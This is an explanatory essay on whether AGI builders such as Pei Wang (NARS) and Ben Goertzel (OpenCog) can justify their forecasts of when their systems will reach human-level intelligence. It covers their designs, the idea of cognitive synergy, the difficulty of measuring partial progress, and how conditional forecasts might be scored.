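# How confidently AGI builders can predict when a planned system will reach human-level intelligence

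## The question and the 2011 exchange that posed it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle about the full range of mental tasks that people handle. Researchers and companies have been trying to build one for decades, and many of them have said when they expect their own system to match human intelligence. A builder, in this sense, is a person or organisation that predicts the performance of a system it is designing. Builders know their plans better than anyone else does, but the machine they are making predictions about does not exist yet. It is not obvious whether thinking about the plan, however much they do it, can justify much confidence in a prediction, or whether only running the machine can.

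In 2011 two AGI builders discussed this question in an interview in h+ Magazine, an online magazine about changing human life through technology. Ben Goertzel interviewed Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, about NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), Wang's design for a general intelligence. Wang had started the work in the mid-1980s, according to *Pei Wang*, a short biography from Digital Futures. He said that the project, as planned, could be completed within ten years, and that in his view the finished system would have human-level intelligence. Goertzel asked whether he knew this already or would have to find out by experiment. Wang replied that nothing was certain, but that he saw "no major remaining conceptual problem".

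When Dambrot (2011) interviewed Goertzel that June for *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, Goertzel was running a company called Novamente and leading OpenCog, an AGI design of his own that he was using to control game characters in virtual worlds. So he had a stake in the question he asked, because it applied to his own project too. The two men in the exchange also belonged to the same small community. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, traces the field's start to two events in 2006, a workshop of about 40 people and the publication of a book that Goertzel co-edited. Mainstream AI had long since turned to specialised problems, after several ambitious attempts to build a thinking machine had failed.

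The exchange took place by email. In *Between Ape and Artilect*, a book that collects these interviews, Goertzel (2013) explains that he sent each person a list of questions, replied to the answers, and then edited the correspondence into a single dialogue. Wang therefore had time to choose his words, so it seems fair to rely on them. The printed order of questions and answers is less reliable, because Goertzel arranged it afterwards.

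In his reply, Wang conceded that his forecast was uncertain but kept the date. This was a small concession, since any engineer will admit that nothing is certain. The forecast rests on the second half of the reply, particularly the word "conceptual". Wang was making a point about the kind of work that remained, and did not deny that there was plenty of it.

### Conceptual and empirical problems

A conceptual problem is an open problem that needs an idea nobody has yet, for instance about what to compute or what intelligence consists of. An empirical problem is an open problem whose guiding ideas are already known. Solving it takes building, measuring and adjusting.

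Engineers tuning the suspension of a new car have an empirical problem. They know what springs and dampers do and have the equations, but they still have to drive the prototype over bad roads to find out how stiff each spring should be. An engineer asked to build a smoke alarm that sounds for a fire but not for burnt toast would have a conceptual problem if nobody knew of any measurable difference between the two kinds of smoke. The engineer would have nothing to adjust until somebody thought of what the sensor should measure.

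It can be hard to tell tuning from a conceptual problem while the work is going on. Suppose the engineer comes to believe that the size of the smoke particles separates fires from toast, builds a sensor for it, and starts looking for the right threshold. This looks like tuning. But if, after several hundred tests, every threshold either misses fires or goes off for toast, the engineer has learned that particle size was the wrong idea and that the problem was conceptual all along.

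Goertzel and Wang agreed in general terms about the consequences of a theoretical mistake. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theoretical foundations of AGI, they wrote that any error in the theory behind a project will eventually show up in the project, and that a technical remedy can rarely correct it. They added that many AGI problems call for theoretical analysis, which experimental and engineering work must often inform.

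That makes it more important whether Wang's reply was right. If it was, a team could plan the remaining work. If he was wrong, good engineering would probably not have rescued the project, and the error might not have become visible until after years of building, which is a problem for anyone who has promised a date. When Wang said there was "no major remaining conceptual problem", he could only report what he had noticed. He was well placed to notice gaps in his own design. Some gaps are plain in advance, like that of the alarm engineer with no candidate measurement, but Goertzel was asking about the ones that come to light only when the tuning fails.

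### Human level and timeline forecasts

A system is "human-level" when its general intelligence matches a person's, but the phrase is incomplete until the speaker states which person, which tasks and which test. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) notes that people differ enormously, that there is no standard set of tasks, and that there is no accepted way of combining different abilities into one level.

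Researchers who want a usable standard have to choose which person, tasks and tests to use, and they choose differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten broad mental abilities, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an older scale of AGI levels whose lowest level requires only that a system equal or slightly beat an unskilled human. A builder could truthfully claim to have met one of these standards while falling well short of the other.

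Wang's own standard is further from everyday usage than either. A year after the exchange, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of a research institute on AGI safety, asked him what he meant by the term. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Wang replied that he meant "computer systems that follow roughly the same principles as the human mind". He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He expected such a system to share many properties with the human mind but not to have the same behaviour or problem-solving abilities as a typical person, because behaviour and abilities also depend on the system's body, initial motivations and experience.

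This explains the "to me" in his forecast. A finished NARS could satisfy Wang and still be unable to do an office job. In his introduction to the field, Wang writes that claims that AGI will happen in a certain year "are only personal opinions", because researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. By that standard, his own ten-year forecast was also a personal opinion, as he more or less concedes with the words "to me".

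A timeline forecast states how likely AGI is by given dates. Kruel (2011), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, used the usual form in a questionnaire sent to AI researchers between 2011 and 2013. It asked for the years by which the respondent gave a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no global catastrophe prevented it. People often shorten such a forecast to its median, the date by which they judge AGI 50% likely, but this leaves out the distance between the three dates, which shows how unsure the forecaster is. Wang gave one number, ten years, without a probability, and Goertzel's question can be read as a request for that probability.

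These dates depend heavily on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares the main forecasts available in early 2026. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Rewording the question without changing the definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power fell in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years.

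Those figures are mostly about whether anyone will have built AGI by a given date, by any method. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) still called such predictions notoriously difficult, although it judged the likely design of a human-level system to be more concrete than ever. A builder's forecast is narrower, since Wang's could come true only through NARS, while a forecast about the whole field comes true if any project succeeds. Wang knew far more about NARS than an outsider could know about the field, but his forecast also required far more to go right in a single project.

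### Three claims inside one date

"My system will be human-level within ten years" sounds like one prediction. It contains three:

1. The ideas suffice. The design needs no further idea that nobody yet has, and the finished system will show the intelligence that its theory predicts.
2. The builder will finish the work on time.
3. The finished system will count as human-level, by a standard that the people hearing the forecast would recognise.

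Any of these claims can be wrong while the other two are right. If Wang's team completes every planned part of NARS within the ten years and everyone accepts his standard, but the system learns poorly because the theory lacks a necessary mechanism, only the claim about the ideas is wrong. If the theory is correct and everyone accepts the standard, but the money runs out in the fourth year or the programming takes twenty-five years, only the schedule is wrong. Finally, the team might finish on time and the system might work as the theory predicts, adapting sensibly with little knowledge and computing power, but most observers might reject Wang's standard and decline to call the system human-level because of what it can actually do.

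The date holds only if all three claims hold, so nobody should be more confident of the date than of the least certain claim. Wang's reply to Goertzel addressed only the claim that the ideas suffice. Showing that there are no conceptual problems would establish that claim, but it would do little to support the schedule, because a team can know exactly what to build and still take twice as long as planned. It also would not persuade anyone who uses "human-level" in another sense.

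The claims also call for different evidence. Wang and Goertzel pressed each other on whether the ideas suffice, and the possible evidence for that is theoretical argument and experiment. The natural evidence for the schedule is how long comparable projects have taken. The standard is partly a matter of agreement, and no experiment can settle it until people agree on what to measure.

The failures are also hard to tell apart in practice. When an AGI project is late, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the builder underestimated the programming or is stuck because the project needs an idea nobody has had, and the builder may not know either. A loose standard for "human-level" makes this worse, because a builder whose finished system disappoints can lower the standard instead of admitting that the ideas fell short. Stating the standard in advance prevents this, which is one reason to ask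 for it before arguing about the year.

Different definitions of AGI do not fully explain the dispute. Sarma and colleagues report that substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are the same, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They disagree partly about what could justify a forecast, and there are four main views. Wang holds that the main ideas of his design are already in place, so the date follows from the plan of work. Goertzel holds that even a sound design has to be built and seen to work before anyone can know that it reaches human level. The frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, in effect hold that steady, measured trends in what their systems can do will support a forecast without any theory of intelligence. Sceptics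 hold that at least one necessary idea is still missing, and that nobody can predict when someone will think of it.

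## Pei Wang: the main ideas are in place, so the date follows from the work plan

Wang's ten-year estimate looks less rash given his definition of intelligence. He wanted to build a machine that handles limited knowledge and time pressure by the same principles as people, whatever skills it ends up with, while most people take "human-level" to mean a machine that can do what people do.

### Intelligence as adaptation

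Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2006) explains what this requires of a system. It must work with finite time and memory, and learn from its own experience. It must also accept new tasks at any moment, including ones its designer never thought of, and work on them in real time.

He reached this definition by asking what should count as intelligent. In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, a development plan he wrote for a 2006 workshop, Wang wants to include normal humans and exclude ordinary computers and most animals. Judging by skill would draw the line in the wrong place, since almost every computer does something better than people. Many people declined to call IBM's Deep Blue intelligent even though it beat the world chess champion, because it could do little besides chess. Wang argues that ordinary programs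 lack any way to cope when they don't have the knowledge or time a problem requires.

Wang therefore judges a system mainly by what it can learn to do, rather than by what it can already do. By this standard, a newborn baby, which can do almost nothing but learns a great deal, is more intelligent than a pocket calculator, which multiplies perfectly but learns nothing. Wang compares NARS to the baby, with "great potential, but little instinct", and its skills would depend on its experience. A system could therefore be highly intelligent in his sense but unable to drive, cook or hold a conversation in English. Wang also told Muehlhauser that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, is not intelligent by his definition, because it is never short of resources.

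The definition matters to the forecast because Wang derives the design from it, and it is easier to predict when a design with few parts will be finished. His non-technical account of the model, *Intelligence* (2022), presents NARS as a chain of design decisions. If intelligence is a single principle, a builder needs one mechanism that follows it and can leave out separate modules for planning, learning, perception and so on. Wang calls this minimalism. Cameras, robot arms, natural language, special hardware and even an education are optional in his plan, since the definition does not require them.

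### How NARS works

NARS has a logic that determines which conclusions it may draw and a control mechanism that determines which of them it spends time on. It stores its beliefs in a formal language called Narsese. The simplest Narsese sentences link two terms. For example, "bird → animal" means that a bird is a kind of animal. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system treats none of its beliefs as axioms, so new evidence can change any of them.

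Each belief carries two numbers, and both come from counting evidence. Take the belief "bird → flier". Every kind of bird that the system knows to fly counts in favour, and the penguin counts against. (Shared properties count too: if fliers have wings and birds have wings, that is also evidence in favour.) With w+ for the amount of favourable evidence and w for the total, the two numbers are:

- frequency: f = w+ / w
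- confidence: c = w / (w + k)

Here k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose the system knows four kinds of bird and all of them fly. Then f = 4/4 = 1, because all the evidence is favourable, and c = 4/5 = 0.8, because there is not much of it.

The confidence shows how far new evidence could move the frequency. After one more observation, the frequency will be either 5/5 = 1 or 4/5 = 0.8. These two possible results are 0.2 apart, which equals 1 − c. After 99 observations the confidence is 0.99, and the next one can move the frequency by at most 0.01. The confidence never reaches 1, because w is always smaller than w + k.

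NARS pools evidence for the same statement from separate sources, which Wang calls revision. Suppose a second source covers five other kinds of bird, three of which fly. Alone, this source gives f = 0.6 and c ≈ 0.83. Pooling these five with the first four gives seven favourable cases out of nine, so f ≈ 0.78 and c = 0.9. Confidence rises even though the two sources disagree, because it depends only on the amount of evidence.

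NARS also derives beliefs that nobody has told it. From "robin → bird" and "bird → animal" it deduces "robin → animal". From "robin → bird" and "robin → flier" it can guess that birds fly, but with a confidence of at most 0.5, because one kind of bird is at most one piece of evidence. Each rule has its own formula for the numbers of the conclusion. None of the formulas needs a prior probability, such as the share of all things that are birds, which a system that knows little usually can't estimate well. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares these formulas with those of PLN, a probabilistic logic that Goertzel's OpenCog uses. The two often give similar values for the product of the two numbers when the prior probabilities are highly uncertain. This modestly supports Wang's rules, since a rival theory gives similar results from different assumptions.

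NARS never has time to draw every conclusion its rules allow, so it gives each concept, task and belief a priority. At each step it randomly picks a concept, then a task and a belief within that concept, favoring those with higher priority, and applies whatever rules fit the pair. It then adjusts the priorities according to how useful the step was. When memory fills up, it discards the items with the lowest priority. The same question may therefore get a better answer when the system is less busy. Wang accepts this, writing that the system's responses are neither fully predictable nor fully repeatable given the task alone.

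This property makes forecasting harder. Even if Wang knew every rule in NARS, he could still be unable to work out from them how well a finished system would do at a particular job, because that would depend on the system's history and on what else it was doing at the time.

Wang's formula for confidence also explains why he told Goertzel that nothing was certain. He regards his theory of intelligence as an empirical conclusion, which evidence can support but not prove. Because evidence is finite, confidence calculated by his formula stays below 1. In *A General Theory of Intelligence Chapter 6. Community and Science*, from his online book, he also rules out a perfect theory of intelligence and hopes only for a better one than those that exist. But the formula rules out certainty about any empirical claim, even that birds fly, so it leaves open whether his confidence in NARS should be 0.99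 or 0.3. In 2011 nobody had ever finished a system of this kind, so there was no direct evidence about how one performs (w = 0, which gives c = 0). Any confidence Wang was entitled to had to be inferred from other evidence, such as how the early versions behaved and how well the theory explained human thinking.

### The plan behind the ten years

Wang's 2006 plan builds the logic in four stages, each of which adds to the one before:

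1. Basic reasoning, with simple statements such as "bird → animal".
2. Compound terms, such as sets and relations, along with similarity and analogy.
3. Statements about other statements, including "if" and "Peter knows that".
4. Procedural reasoning, about events, actions and goals.

The first three stages were mostly finished by 2006, and Wang expected to complete the last "in a few years", with testing and tuning to follow. Those three stages had taken more than two decades, or roughly seven years each. At that pace, the 2011 estimate of ten more years was not far-fetched.

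In the 2011 interview, Wang listed real-time temporal inference (reasoning about the order of events while events continue), emotion, self-monitoring and self-control as still missing. His earlier writings show why he thought these gaps were minor. For temporal inference, the system works out the logical relation and the time order separately, then combines them using rules it already has. It monitors and controls itself with the same kind of operation that would move a robot's arm, applied to its own processes. In *NARS in the Future*, the last chapter of his 2006 book on the project, he suggests that an emotion may amount to an assessment of how the system's overall situation compares with what it desires, which then shifts resources from some tasks to others. The design already included both desires and a way to shift resources.

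At its strongest, Wang's case is that his definition specifies what to build, much of the logic already exists, and he knows how to build each missing piece from parts he already has. Someone in that position can estimate the remaining work much as a programmer estimates the rest of a large program.

Another passage in the same chapter is harder to reconcile with a predicted date. Wang designed the logic mainly by theoretical analysis, but he says the control mechanism also needs experiments. He deliberately put off most of this work because each new set of inference rules would have forced him to change the mechanism's details. Once the logic was stable, he planned to choose a set of test cases and adjust the control settings by hand until the system did well on them. He expected to find a normal range for each setting rather than a single best value, and wrote that the design of the control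 part will never be "done".

Control is hard to treat as a finishing touch. Suppose that answering a question takes five steps of inference, and that at each step the system could use any of twenty beliefs, giving 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible chains. The logic ensures that each step is legitimate, but control determines whether the system finds a useful chain within a second or within a month. If control needed only tuning, Wang could fairly tell Goertzel that no conceptual problem remained. But he could not know in advance that tuning would be enough, because most of it had yet to be done.

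### What became of the estimate

The ten years ended in 2021, and by then the logic had gone largely to plan. *DriftScript* (2026), which describes a programming language for NARS agents, cites a 2013 book by Wang for a logic of nine levels, the ninth of which is self-monitoring. That date is about what one would expect from the earlier pace of seven years a stage. Wang and his collaborators also published on everything he had listed as missing. His annotated bibliography, *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, includes papers on temporal inference in 2015, emotion in 2016, self-awareness and self-control in 2017, and real-time reasoning in 2020. The 2017 paper grew into *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (2018), by Wang, Li and Hammer, in which the system starts with part of its idea of itself and learns the rest.

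Work on the control mechanism fell behind. In *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020) describe the language and the logic as relatively stable but the control mechanism as "still under study and development". The position was much the same in January 2025, when Wang (2025) wrote in *A Logical Model of Intelligence* that current development focuses on the control mechanism and on the channels for input and output. He lists self-control among the topics still under consideration, although it was on the 2011 list and he had published on it eight years before the 2025 paper.

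Wang missed his date. He finished the work he could do by analysis roughly on time, but not the work he had said would need experiment. This fits Goertzel's suspicion that some of the answer could come only from building and testing, but it is far from proof that the design is wrong. Wang runs a small academic project from a non-tenure-track post, according to Digital Futures, and a shortage of programmers would cause the same delay as a missing idea.

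Other work on the project has continued. OpenNARS, the open-source version, still has a thinking machine as its ultimate goal, while a separate version, OpenNARS for Applications, is meant for practical use. Wang's bibliography lists a 2020 paper with Cisco on spotting anomalies in a smart city and a 2022 paper on a driver collision warning from a project of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. His *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a second edition of his logic book in 2025 and a new book in Chinese, *Intelligence Theory*, in 2026. The Cisco and NASA projects combined NARS with other techniques such as deep learning, so they are evidence that it can be a useful component but little evidence about whether it is general.

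A recent benchmark can't be used to measure how often NARS reasons correctly, because it leaves out the problems NARS got wrong. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a set of reasoning problems in ordinary language, each paired with a translation into Narsese. The researchers ran every translation in OpenNARS for Applications and kept only the problems that the program answered correctly. That makes sense if the aim is to test how well another system translates into Narsese.

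### Wang on language models

The systems that most people now associate with AGI were built on a different approach from Wang's. He discussed them in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, an essay he wrote after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. He distinguishes five things that AI researchers try to reproduce: the brain's structure, human behaviour, human capabilities, particular mental functions, and the principle behind them all. He writes that ChatGPT has some claim to be AGI if the goal is to reproduce human behaviour. Wang designed NARS to reproduce the principle, and it is general in the sense that it can attempt any problem it can perceive, with no guarantee of success.

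Wang argued that ChatGPT imitates reasoning without being able to reason. Anyone who can reason can get from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C" whatever the letters stand for. ChatGPT's inferences were good on some subjects and bad on others, and the difference often matched how much training data it had on each. He also expected that such a system would probably be useless for solving problems beyond the current human consensus.

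That last expectation may already have failed. The AGI Society, of which Wang has been vice chair, reports in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. The society adds that the proof remains subject to independent scrutiny. If the proof holds up, an OpenAI model will have gone beyond what people already knew.

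Wang is still not persuaded that language models are the route to AGI. In Owl Byte's *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang*, a Temple University podcast from about 2025, he says that researchers still dispute whether they can deliver AGI, and he presents NARS as an alternative that needs neither massive datasets nor extraordinary computing power. But he thinks the two approaches can complement each other. In the 2023 essay he suggested that NARS might use a language model as a source of knowledge and a way of talking to people, without fully trusting its output. His position is consistent, because he never treated solving a hard problem as the test of intelligence. But it also gives him little reason to change his mind when a rival system succeeds or when his own does not have comparable success.

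### Where the definition stops helping

Wang can be nearly sure that a finished NARS will be intelligent in his sense, because he is designing it to adapt with limited knowledge and resources. But a system can meet this definition with very little ability. In the 2006 plan, he says that even the first-stage version already adapts and copes with shortages of knowledge and time, although it can manage only simple tasks. By his definition, a program with a few facts about birds already has some intelligence. The definition doesn't specify how much intelligence counts as human-level, so a finished NARS could meet it in full and still adapt too slowly, or to too few kinds of situation, to be considered human-level.

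Other researchers have raised related objections to Wang's definition. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, accepts much of it but suggests giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, since people call an animal or a human expert intelligent partly for what it gets done. Stone (2020) calls Wang's case thoughtful and well written but would prefer a more inclusive definition, as his title, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, indicates. Such critics can appeal to Wang's own criteria. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, says that a good working definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. His own does well on simplicity but is too far from common usage to fit comfortably in a forecast for the general public.

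He replies that task success measures the wrong thing. For any given job, he writes, somebody can always design a special tool that beats bare hands, but he would not trade his hands for any tool. Likewise, somebody can always write a program that does well on a fixed set of test problems and can do nothing else. He would instead measure how much a system's abilities change over time, meaning the scope and speed of its adaptation. His 2006 book lists "cannot pass the Turing Test" and "hasn't solved any practical problem" among the invalid criticisms of NARS. Valid ways to criticize it include offering a better definition, choosing better components for the design, or finding an inconsistency in his account.

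Much of this reply is fair, but it supports Wang's definition more than his date. A test of accumulated skill would fail a bright child, and Wang never promised a machine that imitates people. The scope and speed of adaptation could also be measured, so evidence could count against his theory. But both depend heavily on control, the part Wang said he could not settle by theory. To call a finished NARS human-level by his own measure, he would also need figures for people and for the machine, which nobody could have had in 2011. Most listeners would not consider the job done once the design was finished either, because Wang says that NARS would need extensive education before it served any practical purpose. He treats that education as an optional extra outside the plan. He points out that one trained system's memory could be copied into others, but the first system would still have to learn,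 and his plan does not say how long that would take.

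## Ben Goertzel: a sound design still has to be shown to work

Goertzel's own design, OpenCog, depends on experiment even more than Wang's NARS does. NARS has one logic and one control mechanism, while OpenCog has many learning methods. Goertzel thinks general intelligence comes from the way these methods work together, which is hard to check by theory alone.

### The OpenCog design

Goertzel calls his design CogPrime, and his team began to build it in a software framework called OpenCog. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited resources. This is closer to everyday usage than Wang's definition because it is based on what a system gets done. Goertzel also intended a finished and experienced CogPrime to pass practical tests, such as graduating from an online university, so an outsider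 could tell whether he had succeeded.

CogPrime handles six kinds of memory, each in its own way:

- Facts and beliefs, which the probabilistic logic PLN reasons about.
- Skills, which the system stores as small programs and improves by a process modelled on evolution.
- Past and imagined events, which it replays in an internal simulation.
- Sights, sounds and other sensory data, which a deep learning system interprets.
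- Goals, which it stores as statements that compete for resources.
- Attention, meaning a record of which items currently matter, which an artificial economy called ECAN keeps up to date.

When one of these methods gets stuck, the others are supposed to help. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from a high shelf. Its logic could spend hours combining facts about cups, shelves, chairs and ladders. If that happens, the attention mechanism can narrow the search to the few facts that mattered in similar situations. The simulation can then check whether a particular chair would be high enough, and the skill-learning process can work out the movements.

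Goertzel calls this cognitive synergy, and in 2012 he considered it the main ingredient missing from AI. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), he defines mathematically what it means for a process to be stuck, and calls two processes synergetic when each can help the other get unstuck. Roughly, getting help from the other process has to take less effort than continuing alone.

Goertzel's case for CogPrime is a list of fourteen claims, which range from the broad claim that an AGI needs several kinds of memory that can exchange information to the specific claim that PLN is a good way to handle uncertain facts. He argues that a reader who accepts the whole list should probably accept that the design is viable. But he calls the argument qualitative and says that nobody can know for sure how far the design will go. He finds it plausible that CogPrime will reach human level "once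 fully implemented, tuned and tested".

That condition separates Goertzel only slightly from Wang. In an online discussion of the project, a programmer on the OpenCog team wrote that the design needed no major new conceptual breakthrough, which is nearly what Wang said about NARS. Both builders thought they already had the ideas, but Goertzel expected more trouble making the parts fit together.

### Why a half-built system might have little to show

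Goertzel had looked for a way to check progress before a system reaches human level. Goertzel (2008) writes in *AGI Intelligence Testing* that recognizing human-level intelligence is not so hard, but that judging partial progress is much subtler. He proposed a set of preschool-style tests for AI systems that control a body in a three-dimensional world.

Three years later he had begun to suspect that no such test could work. In the blog post *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) call a property of a system "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. They suggest that general intelligence is tricky, partly because of cognitive synergy.

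They ask the reader to imagine that human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten is human-level, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They don't claim that anyone has such a list, and they expect many routes to AGI, but they think real systems would behave roughly like this.

A weak system could still show progress if it beat everything simpler than itself, so Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger hypothesis, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. It holds that for any given task, somebody could write a much simpler program that does the task better than any six of the ten components. They argue that a component built for cooperation is more complicated and harder to build because it has to deal with many other components as well as do its own job. This matched their experience with OpenCog, where preparing a method for close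 integration usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

Suppose a funder measures progress by having each system read a story and answer questions about it. One team enters six of the ten components of a future AGI, and another enters a program that only answers questions about stories. If the hypothesis is right, the second team wins, and a similarly specialized program would win any other test the funder might choose. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers shouldn't worry too much about producing impressive results along the way, because two-thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two-thirds of a human brain.

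They admit that they have proved nothing. Adams, Arel and ten colleagues, including Goertzel, also found progress hard to measure, but for a different reason. In their 2012 roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, they judge a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of progress practically impossible because general intelligence varies so much among people. They also repeat two earlier researchers' warning that a system that meets some of the requirements for AGI might not be extendable to meet the rest. They settled for seven scenarios as milestones.

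The comparison with the brain is weaker. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented under the 2011 post that abilities such as planning need several brain areas to work together, which fits the synergy hypothesis. But he added that an injury can impair one part of self-control and decision-making and leave others intact. Human intelligence therefore seems to tolerate missing parts better than the imaginary ten-component system does.

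In this example, builders could also learn more from measurement than the conclusion suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that each missing component cuts performance to a third. A system with six of the ten components would perform at (1/3)⁴, or about 1% of the full level. With seven it would reach about 4%, and with eight about 11%. All three systems might lose to specialised programs and look like failures to an outsider, but the builders would see performance triple with each added component, which would be good evidence that the components were helping one another. They would know as little as everyone else only if performance stayed flat until they added the last component or two.

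In the comments, Goertzel agreed that people working within one approach can measure their progress, but said the measurements are meaningful only to those who already have confidence in the approach. He thought it was hard to find a measure based only on what a system accomplishes. He argued that testing on many tasks at once doesn't solve the problem, because a bundle of specialised programs would outscore an AGI until the AGI was fairly advanced.

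He did think one kind of test had promise, in which testers would choose a wide variety of tasks, keep them secret beforehand, and watch the systems learn. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their abilities would then jump, in what he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and steady progress would follow.

### Loosemore's objection

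Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, said in a reply to the post that Goertzel was still underestimating the difficulty. He agreed that small changes in a design can have large effects on behaviour, but expected this to happen within components as well as between them. If so, the tuning Goertzel was relying on to finish the system might not work.

Tuning works when a small adjustment gives some sign of whether it was in the right direction. A combination lock gives no such sign, because a number with one wrong digit fails just as completely as a number with every digit wrong. Loosemore thought that designs for a mind would often be like the lock. A slightly better behaviour might require a completely different set of mechanisms. If so, the programmers would keep adjusting settings, make no progress, and not know why.

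His remedy was to stay as close as possible to the design of the human mind. Evolution had already produced that design by trial and error, and he reasoned that similar designs were probably more like the radio.

Goertzel conceded that most of OpenCog's modules were tricky internally too. He answered that careful and creative analysis could still find a design that works, and that his team would then tune its settings, partly by hand and partly automatically. He thought he and Loosemore agreed about the nature of the problem but disagreed about how severe it was.

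Neither Goertzel nor Loosemore had evidence about how common Loosemore's traps are. If they are rare, a good design is most of what a builder needs, and Goertzel could be fairly confident before building anything. If they are common, analysis can't show that a design will work, because success depends on details that the analysis leaves to tuning. Greater sensitivity to details would strengthen Goertzel's explanation for weak partial results, but it would also give people less reason to trust a design that nobody has run.

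### What could count against the design

A result is evidence about a design only if it is more or less likely with a good design than with a bad one. If a sound design and a hopeless one would both do badly with six components out of ten, doing badly is no evidence either way. Someone who gave OpenCog a 30% chance of working at the start should still give it 30% when the sixth component is finished. Goertzel can then fairly say that poor results along the way have not refuted his design, but the years of building are not evidence that it will work either.

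Evidence from an unfinished system could still count against the synergy hypothesis. The most direct evidence would come from testing components in pairs. A team could run OpenCog's logic on a set of problems with the attention mechanism on, then again with it off. If the logic got stuck just as often both times, and other pairs gave similar results after a fair amount of tuning, there would be good reason to doubt the hypothesis. Goertzel could reply that the benefit appears only when more components are present. He might be right, but if he gave this reply after every failed test, no test of a partial system could count against the hypothesis.

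A rival's success would be another kind of evidence. If somebody reached human level with one simple learning method, human-level AGI would not require synergy, although OpenCog might still work.

Goertzel once set his own time-based threshold for reconsidering his approach. Early in the OpenCog project, he thought human-level AGI was reasonably likely within three to ten years. He wrote that he would still consider the work about as worthwhile if this estimate was off by a factor of five. If it was off by a factor of ten, he would seriously consider a different design, or a switch to brain scanning or quantum computing. It was unusual for a builder to state such a limit, but ten times his estimate is thirty to a hundred years, and years without adequate funding might not count because the estimate assumed it.

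### The early forecasts and their conditions

Goertzel said at the time that the estimate of three to ten years was only his best judgment, without proof or rigorous calculation. As far as he could recall, he had assumed in every forecast about his own work that it would be funded. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to determine with reasonable certainty whether the design was adequate for human-level AGI. He also thought that, with care and reasonable luck, as little as $1.5 million a year might produce amazing results within three years.

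He had also given dates in public. The New Atlantis (2009), in its coverage of that year's Singularity Summit, reports that Goertzel had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the caveat "if we really tried", and that he now said he had seven years left. Both statements point to 2016. OpenCog's roadmap later listed full human-level AGI as a milestone for 2019 to 2021.

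Those dates passed without a human-level OpenCog. When Liron Shapira raised the old forecast in a 2026 debate, published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel answered that he had promised AGI in ten years only "If We Really, Really Try", and that the species certainly had not. The 2009 report confirms that he stated the condition before the date passed, which matters because a condition added after a miss would be worthless.

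But the condition that people really try seems to have become more demanding. In the early days of OpenCog, trying meant a few million dollars a year for one team. In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel's examples of really trying were trillion-dollar companies that focus on AGI and governments that make policy about it. If $10 million a year was ample, OpenCog did not need a species-wide effort. It is also odd that the forecast fell from ten years in 2006 to seven in 2009, because time counted from the start of a serious effort should not run down before that effort starts. He may have been joking, but the audience could reasonably have taken 2016 as a predicted date.

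### How to score a forecast whose condition failed

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. That rule is unsuitable for judging forecasters, because it would count a builder who promises AGI in return for funding as right whenever the funding doesn't arrive.

Bookmakers have a better rule for bets that depend on an event which may not take place, such as a bet on a match that might be rained off. If there is no match, everyone gets their money back. Forecasts can work the same way. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a builder gives a 70% chance of AGI within ten years, given full funding:

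- The funding comes and AGI arrives: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- The funding comes and AGI does not arrive: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.
- The funding does not come: no score.

By this rule, if the funding really did fall short, Goertzel's early forecasts are void, and it would be unfair to call them misses. They also give no reason to trust his next forecast, because a void forecast adds nothing to a forecaster's record.

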